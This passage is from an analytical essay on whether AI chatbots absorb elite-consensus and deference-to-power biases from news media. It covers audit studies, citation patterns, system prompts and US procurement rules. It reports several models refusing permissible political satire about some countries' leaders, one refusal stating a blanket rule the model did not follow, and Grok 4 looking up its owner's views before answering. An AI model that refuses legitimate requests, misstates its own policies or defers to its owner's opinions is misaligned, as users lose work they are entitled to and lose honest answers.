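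Overall, GPT-4o was closest to journalists who were politically centrist, worked full-time and had employers with a background in television. It was furthest from those who were right-leaning, worked part-time or had no degree. The paper's title therefore describes the average fairly, but the gaps were often small and the pattern varied. In Britain, left-leaning journalists were the closest, with a similarity of 0.80, compared with 0.77 for centrists and 0.75 for the right. In the United States, left-leaning journalists were also closer than centrists on truth and ethics. The centrist pattern was strongest in Germany, where, according to Kang and colleagues, the political centre resembles the British and American left.

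The similarity measure could produce some of this pattern. It is based on the Wasserstein distance, the average number of points that answers would have to move to turn one set into another. Suppose GPT-4o always answers 3 on a five-point scale. If 60 percent of one group of journalists also answer 3 and the rest are split between 2 and 4, the distance is 0.4. If another group is split between 1 and 5, the distance is 2. Dividing each distance by the largest possible distance, 4, and subtracting the result from 1 gives similarities of 0.9 and 0.5. A model that answers cautiously, near the middle of the scale, will resemble whichever group does the same, even if it has learned nothing from the news.

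Two of the survey's questions directly concern deference to power. GPT-4o's similarity to different groups varied most on the question of how important it is for journalists to "convey a positive image of political leaders". In Britain, the question about supporting government policy produced the second-largest variation. GPT-4o's answers to both questions were far from those of right-leaning journalists, but the distance measure doesn't show whether GPT-4o rated these roles as more or less important than those journalists did.

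Even an answer that rejected both roles would be weak evidence of independence, because a model could endorse independence in a survey and still rely on official claims when it writes about a war. Kang and colleagues cite research on American journalists who embraced the traditional role of monitoring events and those in power, but in practice relied on elite sources and deferred to certain authoritative institutions.

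Santurkar and colleagues (2023) had earlier compared models with the general public, using Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. According to Kang and colleagues' summary, they found that OpenAI's models were generally closest to liberals but sometimes reflected conservative views, particularly on religion. Comparisons by income and education are more relevant to elite consensus than comparisons by party, since leaders of both parties tend to be richer and better educated than their voters. GPT-4o's distance from journalists without degrees is a small piece of evidence of this kind, but it may only reflect politics, because Kang and colleagues looked at each characteristic separately and journalists without degrees may also be further to the right.

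*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared one-sentence summaries of BBC articles by 27 models with the BBC's own. Three GPT models judged whether each summary was "framed" to convey a particular view. Models without special training on news summaries framed their summaries more often than the BBC did on every topic, and most often on political news. Models trained on the BBC's summaries did so less often, by 8 to 19 percentage points.

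The model trained on BBC text may have scored better because the judges regard the BBC's style as neutral, and not because the model itself became more neutral. In that case, imitating the style would improve a model's score whatever else it had absorbed. One of the paper's examples suggests this. A BBC summary counted as unframed even though it repeated scientists' favourable opinion of their own work, that tagging basking sharks had given "valuable insights". GPT-3's summary reported only that several sharks arriving in Scottish waters had been tagged, yet it counted as framed, supposedly because it made tagging look dangerous for the sharks.

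Pastorino and Moosavi measured whether a summary is framed but did not measure which view it favours. An elite consensus would be especially hard to detect with this method, because a premise that sources, journalists and judges all share is likely to look like plain fact.

### Which leaders will models criticise?

An audit can avoid some of these problems by making the same request about different countries. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) comes fairly close to a set of matched cases. The Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in March 2026. Its requests to each model included a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and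 Turkey) and five don't (Britain, Chile, Japan, Taiwan and the United States).

On average, the models refused 34 percent of these requests for the restrictive countries and 14 percent for the others. Grok 4 Fast refused none in either group, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one of the larger gaps, at 59 percent versus 16 percent. Claude refused all five requests for a flyer against the king of Thailand but fulfilled all five for a flyer against Charles III, and these two are about as closely matched as real heads of state can be. Its refusal to write a flyer about Turkey's president included the claim that the rule applied to every political figure in every country.

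Herman and Chomsky's propaganda model predicts harsh treatment of the US government's enemies and gentle treatment of the US government and its allies. These results don't fit that prediction. Turkey and Thailand are American allies, Saudi Arabia is a close partner, and China is a rival, but all four got more protection than Donald Trump did. This counts against the simplest version of the worry, in which American chatbots shield American leaders, but it is only weak evidence against elite-consensus bias, because attacks on Trump are ordinary partisan politics.

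Taiwan also fits the pattern poorly. It has no actively enforced law against criticising the authorities, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 19 of the Board's 40 requests about it (47.5 percent), compared with 7.5 percent for the other four permissive places, each of which also had 40 requests. The models may have learned to treat anything near a dispute with China as delicate, or they may be cautious about sensitive subjects in general, largely regardless of any place's laws.

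The Board also asked for yes-or-no opinions. The models refused to answer 41 percent of the time for both groups, but the answers they gave differed. They were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, and less likely to answer that there were good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones, often on the grounds that protesting there is dangerous. Preferring a free government to a repressive one isn't a bias in itself. But Llama 4 Maverick sometimes justified support for the American government as a "civic duty", which is much more debatable, since many Americans think their civic duty is to oppose a government they disagree with.

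The Oversight Board couldn't determine why the models behaved this way. It lists biases in the training data, post-training, deliberate restrictions, or some combination of these as possible causes. Tang (2026), in *Meta Oversight Board study*, adds that companies might have weighed their risks and liabilities. The language of the question can't be the reason, because the Board asked everything in English. Waight and colleagues, by contrast, compared answers in different languages. The models' own explanations don't help, since a model can state a policy that it doesn't follow. The ten hand-picked places also differ in many ways besides their speech laws, so the link with those laws is only a correlation.

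### Why a model might give a centrist answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether their country should stay in a military alliance. It answers that there are arguments on both sides, but that membership has generally kept the country safe. The answer may reflect the most common view in its pretraining text. The company could also have trained it to sound balanced, which in practice meant taking a position somewhere between the main parties. Or the chatbot might have answered differently if the user had asked who pays for the alliance, or had not asked for an opinion.

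Comparing base models with their assistant versions helps to separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, analysed 88,110 answers from 11 models and found that models trained to follow instructions generally leaned further left than base models. Rozado found the same. Pretraining therefore seems to produce models close to the centre, and post-training seems to move them left, which would be hard to explain if centrist answers came from post-training alone.

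But Rozado also points out that base models often give incoherent answers, which can make them look moderate. If a base model has a real lean of −0.5 but answers at random 60 percent of the time, its average score will be 0.4 × −0.5, or −0.2. An auditor could easily mistake this for a moderate view that the model learned from mainstream news.

Post-training also affects whether a model gives an opinion at all. The Oversight Board found that Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were especially reluctant to give one, while Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and both DeepSeek models almost never refused. Anthropic says it trains Claude to be even-handed about politics. Differences this large probably come from the companies' choices rather than from the web text their models share. A refusal reveals little about a model's assumptions, so audits that drop refusals may reveal least about the models trained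 hardest to be neutral.

The form of the question can change the result too. Faulborn and colleagues used ten different introductions and three versions of each statement, one of which reversed its political meaning. The wording significantly affected the scores, and the Political Compass made some models, such as GPT-3.5, look more biased than questions from the World Values Survey did. Their formula is

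bias = (B_right − B_left) / 2

where each B is the share of statements from that side that the model agrees with, minus the share it disagrees with. A model that agrees with 90 percent of the statements on each side and disagrees with the rest gets (0.8 − 0.8) / 2 = 0. It would look perfectly centrist, although it may just be agreeable.

Reversed statements detect this habit well, but they work poorly when a statement concerns something that both sides accept. One statement is that it is good to have a strong leader who doesn't have to bother with parliament and elections. Its "political opposite" is that it is good to have a democratic leader who works with parliament and answers to voters. Faulborn and colleagues had to assign one to the left and the other to the right, so a model that prefers elected government gets a partisan score for a principle that the main parties in most democracies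 profess.

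## What enters after pretraining: live search, company decisions and political pressure

Live search and a company's instructions can make a chatbot repeat an official position, but they can also hide a bias its model inherited from the news. Suppose a base model leaves out the main objection to a war in 70 percent of its answers. If the company instructs the assistant to mention the other side, the figure might fall to 20 percent. If the search tool then returns three wire stories quoting the defence ministry, the figure might rise to 60 percent. An auditor who saw only that final figure might blame the pretraining data, although search added 40 percentage points.

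Researchers can measure the effect of search by switching it off. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, gave six chatbots multiple-choice questions about stories that the BBC had just published in six languages. The models in this comparison got 89 to 97 percent right with search and 51 to 61 percent without it. Guessing among five options would give 20 percent, so the models could often pick the most plausible answer from what they already knew. Search therefore matters a great deal, but inherited expectations can still influence answers about new events.

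The chatbots also tended to base their answers on whatever pages they found. A BBC Hindi article reported that Indians make up 7 percent of the world's merchant sailors, but the search tools returned English pages that put the figure at 10 to 12 percent, and the models answered from those. When answering questions in Hindi, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. An assumption common in English sources could therefore reach Hindi readers through search, even if the model had learned nothing from those sources in pretraining.

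### Which outlets chatbots cite

Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, counted 366,087 citations in answers that 12 models gave to real users between March and May 2025. About 9 percent led to news outlets, and these varied a lot by company:

| Share of news citations | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most-cited outlet | Reuters, 22.8% | Indiatimes, 4.3% | BBC, 3.2% |
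| Top 20 outlets together | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The Associated Press came second for OpenAI's models, with 12.2 percent, so two wire agencies supplied more than a third of the models' news citations. In the old count of front-page sources from the University of Oregon's course notes, wire stories relied on government sources more than newspapers' own stories did. If that is still true, a preference for wire agencies would bring more official sources into a chatbot's answers without making the answers lean left or right.

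The OpenAI models gave 85.2 percent of their news citations to outlets in the centre, although Yang describes the overall pattern as a liberal bias. An outlet counts as centre here if neither Democrats nor Republicans dominated among the Twitter users who shared its links. This group includes Reuters, the Financial Times and the New York Times, and a study of elite consensus would need to begin with it.

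Chatbots also seem to draw on fewer outlets than a conventional news search. In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) requested the latest news on 24 topics every day for a week in May 2025. Google News returned an average of 19.8 different outlets per topic, compared with 15.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 13.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 11.1 for GPT-4o mini, though Gemini's shortfall was small enough to be chance. GPT-4o mini and Claude also returned outlets somewhat further right than Google News did. This is consistent with Yang, because a list can be further right than Google News and still lean left.

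Claude was unusual in favouring institutions' own websites. It promoted those of the White House and the Centers for Disease Control, but also those of the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch, which often criticise governments. Minici and colleagues think Claude may do this to rely less on journalists' accounts. This could reduce the influence of bias in the news, or it could show users official claims before any journalist has checked them.

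Commercial deals may also affect how prominently a system features an outlet. Minici and colleagues listed 68 outlets that have partnerships with OpenAI, and found that GPT-4o mini ranked them higher and gave them more space than the other systems did. OpenAI may favour its partners, but some of these outlets allow OpenAI's crawlers and block its rivals', so the difference could also arise because OpenAI can access articles that its rivals can't.

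*Revealed* (2026), a report by the British think tank IPPR, found that ChatGPT cited the Guardian, which has a deal with OpenAI, in 58 percent of its answers to 100 news questions, but never cited the BBC, which refuses to let OpenAI use its content. Google's AI Overviews cited the BBC in 52.5 percent of their answers. OpenAI replied that it respects publishers' choices, according to City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*. Britain's most popular and trusted news organisation was therefore missing from ChatGPT's answers for reasons unrelated to what the model had learned about it.

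These lists can change quickly. In Yang's data, from less than a year earlier, the Guardian had 0.6 percent of the OpenAI models' news citations. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one is a share of answers to questions about British news and the other a share of citations worldwide, but the gap is very large. It is safer to conclude that ChatGPT relies on a few large outlets than to predict which ones. Government websites are also common sources. Press Gazette reports that they supplied 23 percent of the sources in IPPR's test, compared with 40 percent for journalism.

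None of these studies separates mainstream outlets from critical ones. Yang's data are public, so researchers could do this fairly easily by looking up the cited outlets on D'Alonzo and Tegmark's map. Users probably won't push companies to cite a wider range of outlets. In 1,534 comparisons where people chose between two answers that cited news, Yang found no sign that the outlets' politics or quality affected their choice.

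### When chatbots cite foreign state media

Several think tanks worry instead that search exposes users to foreign propaganda. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five languages on the war in Ukraine. Of 300 answers, 18 percent cited a source that ISD attributes to the Russian state, such as the broadcaster RT or a site linked to Russian intelligence.

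Neutral questions produced these citations 11 percent of the time, loaded questions 18 percent, and requests for evidence to support a fixed pro-Russian view 24 percent. The increase is partly the user's doing, because someone who requests sources for a Russian claim will often need Russian sources. Suzgun and colleagues found a related weakness when they put false details into their questions. The most vulnerable chatbot accepted the false detail 64 percent of the time. An auditor who uses loaded questions could therefore mistake a chatbot's willingness to go along with the user for a view of its own.

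Siskind (2026) reports a much higher figure in *AI-Amplified Narratives*, written for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American think tank that treats these citations as a threat to national security. When Siskind asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan, 57 percent of their answers cited what FDD calls "state-aligned propaganda."

FDD's regional experts decided by hand which outlets to include. Government funding alone didn't qualify an outlet, and they left out the BBC because it has editorial independence. They included Al Jazeera because Qatar mostly funds it, members of the ruling family run it, and Qatar restricts its press. These are good reasons to be careful, especially with Al Jazeera's coverage of Qatar. But knowing who controls an outlet isn't enough to judge whether a particular article about Gaza is accurate.

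The decision could change the result a lot. Siskind reports that the chatbots cited Al Jazeera 52 percent of the time. If this figure and the 57 percent are shares of the same set of answers, only about 5 percent of answers cited another outlet on the list but not Al Jazeera. Removing Al Jazeera from the list could then leave the total anywhere from 5 to 57 percent, depending on how many of the answers that cited it also cited another listed outlet, such as Turkey's state-run Anadolu Agency.

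Congress.gov, the website of the American legislature, was the second most-cited source, after Wikipedia and ahead of Al Jazeera. FDD doesn't count it as state-aligned because FDD is concerned with foreign governments. A study of deference to power would also have to count American official sources.

One of Siskind's examples also shows how hard it is to infer bias from citations. ChatGPT answered that Israel controlled more than 50 percent of Gaza, and cited an Al Jazeera article that gave 70 percent and a Palestinian website that gave 81 percent. Siskind calls this a serious factual divergence, but all three figures could be right, because the 70 percent referred to "no-go zones" and the 81 percent included areas under displacement orders, which an army doesn't necessarily control. Siskind also accepts that chatbots' answers are often more balanced than the sources they cite, so counting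 citations can overstate the bias in what users read.

### Gaps in coverage

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, in 33 percent of their answers. It suggested that Russia was "grooming" language models by flooding the web with text for them to find. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Misinformation Review, proposes that the cause is instead data voids, which are gaps left when reliable outlets haven't covered a subject. A search tool will then return whatever it can find, which may be propaganda.

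To compare the two explanations, the researchers gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from two countries, repeating each prompt four times. Of the 416 answers, 5 percent supported a false claim and 8 percent linked to a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the claim was disputed or unverified. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

Ten of the prompts concerned narrow claims, such as details about supposed biological laboratories, and three concerned famous claims that major news organisations had already debunked. Pravda links appeared in 34 of the 320 answers to the narrow prompts and in none of the 96 answers about famous claims. If the links had been equally likely for both kinds of prompt, we would expect them in about eight of the 96 answers about famous claims.

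This is decent evidence that gaps matter, though three famous claims are very few and nearly all the links came from Copilot. The two explanations are also compatible. Anyone trying to influence chatbots would do best by writing about subjects that everyone else ignores, and the study accepts that propagandists can create such gaps deliberately. Siskind also gives an example that fits less well. Asked for the latest casualty figures in Ukraine, which is hardly an obscure subject, Claude cited Pravda, although none of the first 100 Google results did. (Trustworthy casualty figures are scarce, so there may still have been a gap of a kind.)

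The same mechanism could weaken or strengthen an elite consensus. Suppose the large outlets ignore an ally's abuses, as the propaganda model predicts. A user who asks about them may get an answer based on a careful critical outlet, a human rights group or an enemy government's website, because only they covered the story. Search could therefore correct the omission or replace it with something worse. On a subject with thousands of similar mainstream articles, the search tool is much more likely to return the consensus.

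### Grok's instructions

Companies can change a chatbot's answers without retraining it by editing its system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. Elon Musk's company xAI has published Grok's system prompt, so Grok is unusually easy to study.

In May 2025 xAI instructed Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. Fortune (2025) reported that in July xAI added instructions to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" views if they were well supported. Grok's answers then seemed to move to the right, and one mentioned "needed reforms like Project 2025", a conservative plan for the American government.

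The technology site The Decoder summarises a New York Times analysis of what happened next. Grok praised Adolf Hitler, and xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction about political incorrectness. On 11 July xAI instructed Grok not to "blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". Grok had said on 8 July that there were "potentially infinite" genders, but now it called that idea "subjective fluff" and claimed there were only two. On 15 July xAI restored an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers.

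Pretraining can't easily explain a reversal within three days, so the timing is fairly good evidence that the instructions mattered. It isn't conclusive, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently on different tries, and xAI was also introducing a new model, Grok 4, that month. The reported changes were about partisan disputes, so they don't show whether distrust of the media made Grok more critical of positions that both parties share. An instruction to distrust newspapers also doesn't specify whom to trust instead.

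Grok 4 sometimes searched for the views of its owner, Elon Musk, before answering a question. The Decoder reports that it did this for abortion, immigration and the First Amendment, but not when someone asked for the best type of mango. Its published prompt didn't tell it to do this and recommended sources representing all sides. The programmer Willison quotes xAI's explanation that the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and, because xAI had made it, looked for the company's or Musk's position in order to match it. xAI then added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from independent analysis.

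These prompts changed so often that they are poor evidence about Grok today. In February 2026, Suzgun and colleagues found that Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 percent of its answers, far more than any other chatbot they tested. Their questions came from BBC articles, and xAI may be less careful than its rivals about respecting publishers' blocks. Still, Grok evidently used mainstream media despite a history of warnings about it.

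### The American rules on "woke AI"

The American government has put pressure on every company that wants to sell it a language model. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires the models agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said its main target was diversity, equity and inclusion, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025).

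The detailed guidance is milder in tone. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), the director of the Office of Management and Budget, gave agencies until March 2026 to put the two principles into their purchasing rules. Agencies may also ask companies for bias test results and details of their system prompts. The guidance excludes national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

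A contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires that a company's system, by default, not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The company must test for bias and correct any that the government finds, at its own expense. If it fails to do so in time, the department can withhold payment or end the contract.

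Other agencies have followed. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, drafted its own clause. In August, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had major objections. A trade group representing Microsoft and OpenAI called the standards vague and asked for a duty to make "commercially reasonable efforts" instead, according to *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (SUN MEDIA, 2026), a Taiwanese digest of foreign reports. The agency issued the clause around the start of October. *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) found some of the earlier critics relieved but still worried about how it would work. Later in October, the Pentagon sent guidance to its own buyers (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

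The Energy Department's clause, read literally, would forbid elite-consensus bias, because a position that both parties share is still a viewpoint. The truth-seeking principle could also help, because it requires a model to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is contradictory. But the government decides whether a company has complied, so officials would judge whether a model treats criticism of officials fairly.

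### What the neutrality tests measure

Vought and the Energy Department suggest testing models with prompt pairs, which are matching requests from opposite political sides. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their own neutrality tests. Anthropic's uses such pairs, and OpenAI's varies the wording of questions on each subject from liberal to conservative.

Prompt pairs are a sensible way to detect partisan slant, because it is easy to see when a model writes a detailed essay for one party and a grudging one for the other. But a test that contains only party pairs can miss a bias toward one policy over another. Suppose an auditor requests an argument for a larger military budget, first on Democratic grounds and then on Republican ones, and a judge gives each essay 8 out of 10. The gap between the parties is zero, even though an essay arguing for deep cuts, which the test doesn't request, might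 score only 4.

A model that argues equally well for both sides can still give one-sided answers when a user just asks a question. SUN MEDIA reports that in a Washington Post test on about 29 sensitive issues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on almost all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 43 percent of the time and both sides 47 percent of the time, and never gave only right-leaning arguments. A company that responded by aiming for more answers with both sides would probably reduce the partisan slant, but might not change the assumptions that both sides share.

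### How far do "ownership" and "flak" fit?

Herman and Chomsky's ownership filter mostly works indirectly, but a chatbot that looks up its owner's opinion before answering is a very direct case, even if xAI didn't intend it. However, the theory is about interests that media owners share, while Musk's views on immigration or gender are one owner's position in a dispute between the parties. Sinclair's purchase of local television stations is a closer comparison, because there too one owner's partisan views reached the audience.

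The term "flak" fits some of the US government's treatment of Anthropic quite well. According to SUN MEDIA, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke" company after it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. He ordered agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and Trump later said he no longer saw the company as a security threat. Few newspapers have faced anything as severe. But the dispute was about how the military could use Claude, and there is no evidence here that it changed what Claude tells users about politics.

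The purchasing rules are closer to the government advertising that Di Tella and Franceschelli studied in Argentina, since a company that displeases the government can lose income. But the American rules are public, and they give a company time to correct a problem before it loses money. Microsoft and Nvidia can also defend themselves far better than a local newspaper. To show that the rules affect answers, researchers would need to compare models before and after a contract, or the versions a company sells to the government with those it sells to everyone else.

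The analogy with Herman and Chomsky's five filters is weakest on the direction of the pressure. The filters are supposed to keep mainstream news from threatening powerful people, so powerful people should want chatbots to rely on it. Musk's company, xAI, instead warned Grok against doing so. Hostility to the press isn't enough to refute the theory, since Herman and Chomsky counted attacks by Accuracy in Media as flak, one of the five filters. But groups like that wanted to change what newspapers printed, whereas xAI wanted its chatbot to discount what they printed.

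The simplest explanation is that American elites are divided over gender, diversity and the media, and one side is using a company and the presidency against the other. The propaganda model predicts open conflict in such cases, so we can learn little from them about subjects on which the two sides agree.

Some of the pressure over foreign wars pushes chatbots towards mainstream news. ISD wants chatbots to blacklist Russian state sources or at least label them. FDD wants companies to rank all the outlets on its list lower, and wants the White House to use the same purchasing rules to test whether they have. Readers would probably lose few well-supported challenges to Western policy if chatbots removed RT, but could lose many if they removed Al Jazeera, because a greater share of its coverage went to Palestinian casualties.

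## How a direct test would work, and how to tell bias from justified agreement

A chatbot that repeats what governments, experts and large newspapers agree on may be right. The leaders of both main American parties accept that smoking causes cancer because the evidence is overwhelming, and a language model that treats this as a fact isn't deferring to anyone. A test that counted every agreement with officials as bias would give a better score to a model that contradicted them even when they were right.

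Accuracy and political bias are also hard to separate. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during post-training, on datasets meant to teach truthfulness. These models tended to lean left. The true answers to some of the questions in those datasets may align with left-wing views, or the people who built the datasets may have chosen questions whose true answers do. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that models lean left partly because their training text reflects an academic or expert consensus. Both papers are about partisan slant, but an elite consensus raises the same problem, because a model could have learned it from good evidence or from repetition alone.

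Agreement among experts is strong evidence only if they reached their conclusions independently. Suppose a claim has a 50 percent chance of being true, and each expert who examines it gets the right answer 70 percent of the time. If three experts work separately and all endorse the claim, the odds in its favour are (0.7 / 0.3)³, or about 13 to 1, a probability of 93 percent. If two of them just repeat the first, the probability is still 70 percent. A hundred newspapers quoting one intelligence briefing likewise provide about as much evidence as one newspaper. But they add a hundred articles to a training corpus, so a model whose confidence in a claim depends on how often it appears could become far too confident.

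A fair test therefore needs some standard other than whether the model agrees with elites. Researchers could use claims that later events proved true or false, use questions on which elites and the public disagree, or check whether the model treats matched cases consistently.

### Claims that events later settled

Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, leaders of both American parties largely accepted that the country had chemical and biological weapons. Inspectors later found no stockpiles. Asking a current chatbot about this would reveal very little, because its training text includes the outcome. The test needs a model trained only on text written before the invasion.

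*Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes a series of such models. Researchers made each version by training the previous year's model on text available in the next year. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) turns these into models that can follow instructions, and checks for leaks of later knowledge by testing whether they know who won American presidential elections. The version that stops in 1999 got 1992 right and all five later elections wrong. It answered "Obama" for 2020, which is odd for a model from 1999 unless the question mentioned the name. The paper warns that an article with the wrong publication date can let later knowledge in.

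Researchers could ask a model trained only on text up to 2002 how likely official claims were to be true, and score each answer by the squared difference between its probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false). Suppose leaders of both parties accepted 20 claims, of which 15 were true. A model that gave every claim a 95 percent chance would have an average score of 0.23, and one that gave every claim 75 percent would have a better average of 0.19. The first model would be too trusting, even though most of the claims were true.

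This yardstick is limited because events settle few political claims, and the famous settled claims are often famous because the elites were wrong. To avoid choosing only those, researchers should take every checkable claim from a set of debates or speeches. A belief that turned out false may also have been reasonable at the time. These dated models are also small (the instruction-tuning paper compares them with models such as GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 3B), so the results might not apply to a current chatbot.

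### Gaps between leaders and the public

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank, has asked opinion leaders and the American public the same foreign policy questions since the 1970s. Its *2016 opinion leader survey* found that the two groups agreed on the broad outlines of foreign policy, but leaders were much more convinced that trade creates jobs, and the groups disagreed about the threat posed by immigration. If a model's answers consistently matched the leaders' where the two groups differ, that would fit the hypothesis.

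It wouldn't show that the leaders were wrong. Whether trade creates jobs is a question for economists, and a majority of the public can be mistaken about it. The Council's "leaders" also include academics and people from campaign groups, so researchers would have to separate the officials and business leaders from the rest, then check that both parties' leaders agreed.

The gaps between leaders and citizens may also be smaller than critics of the foreign policy establishment assume. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared the two groups' answers to 1,504 matched questions from 1975 to 2018. *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* (Guntermann and Lenz, 2022) reports that the correlation between them ranged from 0.38 in 2016 to 0.80 in 1986. After Kertzer adjusted for demographic differences, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. Guntermann and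 Lenz checked this with data from other studies and found a correlation of 0.87 even without the adjustment.

A correlation can hide a large gap, though. If support for every policy were 30 points higher among leaders than among the public, the correlation would be 1. The demographic adjustment also compares leaders with demographically similar people rather than with the public as a whole. If leaders support a policy more because they are better educated than most people, the gap still exists, and news that follows the leaders would favour the views of an unusual group. So researchers should use the raw gap between leaders and the public on each question.

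Surveys may be more useful for testing what a model believes about the public. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,852 leaders with 13,687 members of the public between 2004 and 2024. The leaders consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. Researchers could ask a model to estimate public support for the same policies and see whether it makes the same mistake. They could check its estimates against the polls, whereas questions about which policy is best often have no right answer. However, the model may remember the polls, and ordinary people can hold the same stereotype. In an experiment, Kertzer and colleagues found that leaders misjudged the public more than the public misjudged itself, but only the difference between the two errors would point to elites as the source.

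### Consistency across matched cases

The third yardstick is consistency, which can be checked without knowing which side is right. If a model calls an attack on a hospital a war crime when Russia is responsible, it should do the same when an American ally is responsible for an identical attack.

However, real events are never identical, and models' training data contains much more about some than others. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares English-language news coverage of 22 conflict zones and finds 0.29 articles per violent event in Myanmar but 63.9 in Israel. A vague answer about Myanmar could therefore come from a lack of training data rather than from bias. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing pairs of events with similar amounts of coverage or by inventing the events.

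A model could also be perfectly consistent but inaccurate if it treated every government's account of every war as true. Consistency still seems the best main measure, because people who disagree about a war can often agree that the same rules should apply to both sides. Testing the model on settled claims can then show whether it consistently accepts false accounts, and surveys can help to choose the topics.

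### Placing a model on the establishment axis

Nobody has run the test described below. It combines published methods, adapting those that were built for other purposes.

D'Alonzo and Tegmark gave every phrase a number, called its loading, that measures how strongly the phrase is associated with either end of the establishment axis. Researchers could ask a model to write several hundred news articles on the same topics, then keep the loadings fixed and find the position on the axis that best explains the model's phrase counts. If they instead recalculated everything with the model included among the outlets, the axis might shift to capture the difference between human and machine writing.

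A simplified formula for the expected count of a phrase is

M = s × exp(b × v)

where b is the phrase's loading, v is the model's position, and s allows for the amount of text. If k is the number of times the model actually used the phrase, the log-likelihood is

ln L = Σ (k × ln M − M) + constant

with the sum running over all the phrases. The best estimate of v is the one that makes this as large as possible.

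In the invented example used earlier, mainstream outlets A and B each used "defense industry" 90 times and "military industrial complex" 10 times, while the critical outlet C used them 30 and 70 times. If the loadings are 1 and −1, A and B are at 1.10 and C is at −0.42. Suppose a model uses the phrases 30 and 10 times. Its likelihood is highest at v = 0.55, which is closer to A and B than to C. But the standard error is 0.18, so the true position could easily be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. With 200 uses in the same proportion, the standard error falls to 0.08. D'Alonzo and Tegmark plotted only newspapers with at least 200 uses of their chosen phrases, and that would be a sensible minimum for a model too. (One article may repeat a phrase several times, so researchers should calculate the real margin of error by resampling whole articles.)

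The full version would estimate the model's left-right position at the same time, using phrases from several topics. The researchers would also need a few checks:

- They should score some real outlets that played no part in calculating the loadings. If these don't end up roughly where their published ratings would put them, the method won't work for models either.
- They should have the model rewrite articles from both CNN and the Canary. If both sets move in the same direction, the model's style is affecting the score.
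- They should ask for straight news reports, because the axis may partly separate reports from essays.

The loadings come from articles published in 2019 and 2020, so they are most reliable for events from those years. For a newer war, researchers would have to recalculate them from recent news. Even then, this measure can't detect a premise that every outlet shares.

### Counting official and unofficial sources

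If a model has picked up journalists' reliance on officials, its own articles should contain many official sources. Researchers could sort the sources into official and unofficial, then compare articles by two models trained on different news. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of sources they need in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

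where p₁ and p₂ are the official shares. Telling 60 percent from 50 percent takes about 385 independent sources per group, and telling 55 percent from 50 percent takes about 1,560.

Sources in the same article aren't independent, because a report on a Pentagon briefing will mostly quote the Pentagon. Researchers should therefore multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of sources per article and ρ measures how alike they are. With five sources per article and a ρ of 0.2, the sample needed in each group rises from 385 sources to 693, or about 139 articles. For their study of war victims, AlShebli and colleagues used generalised estimating equations, a kind of regression that can allow for this clustering.

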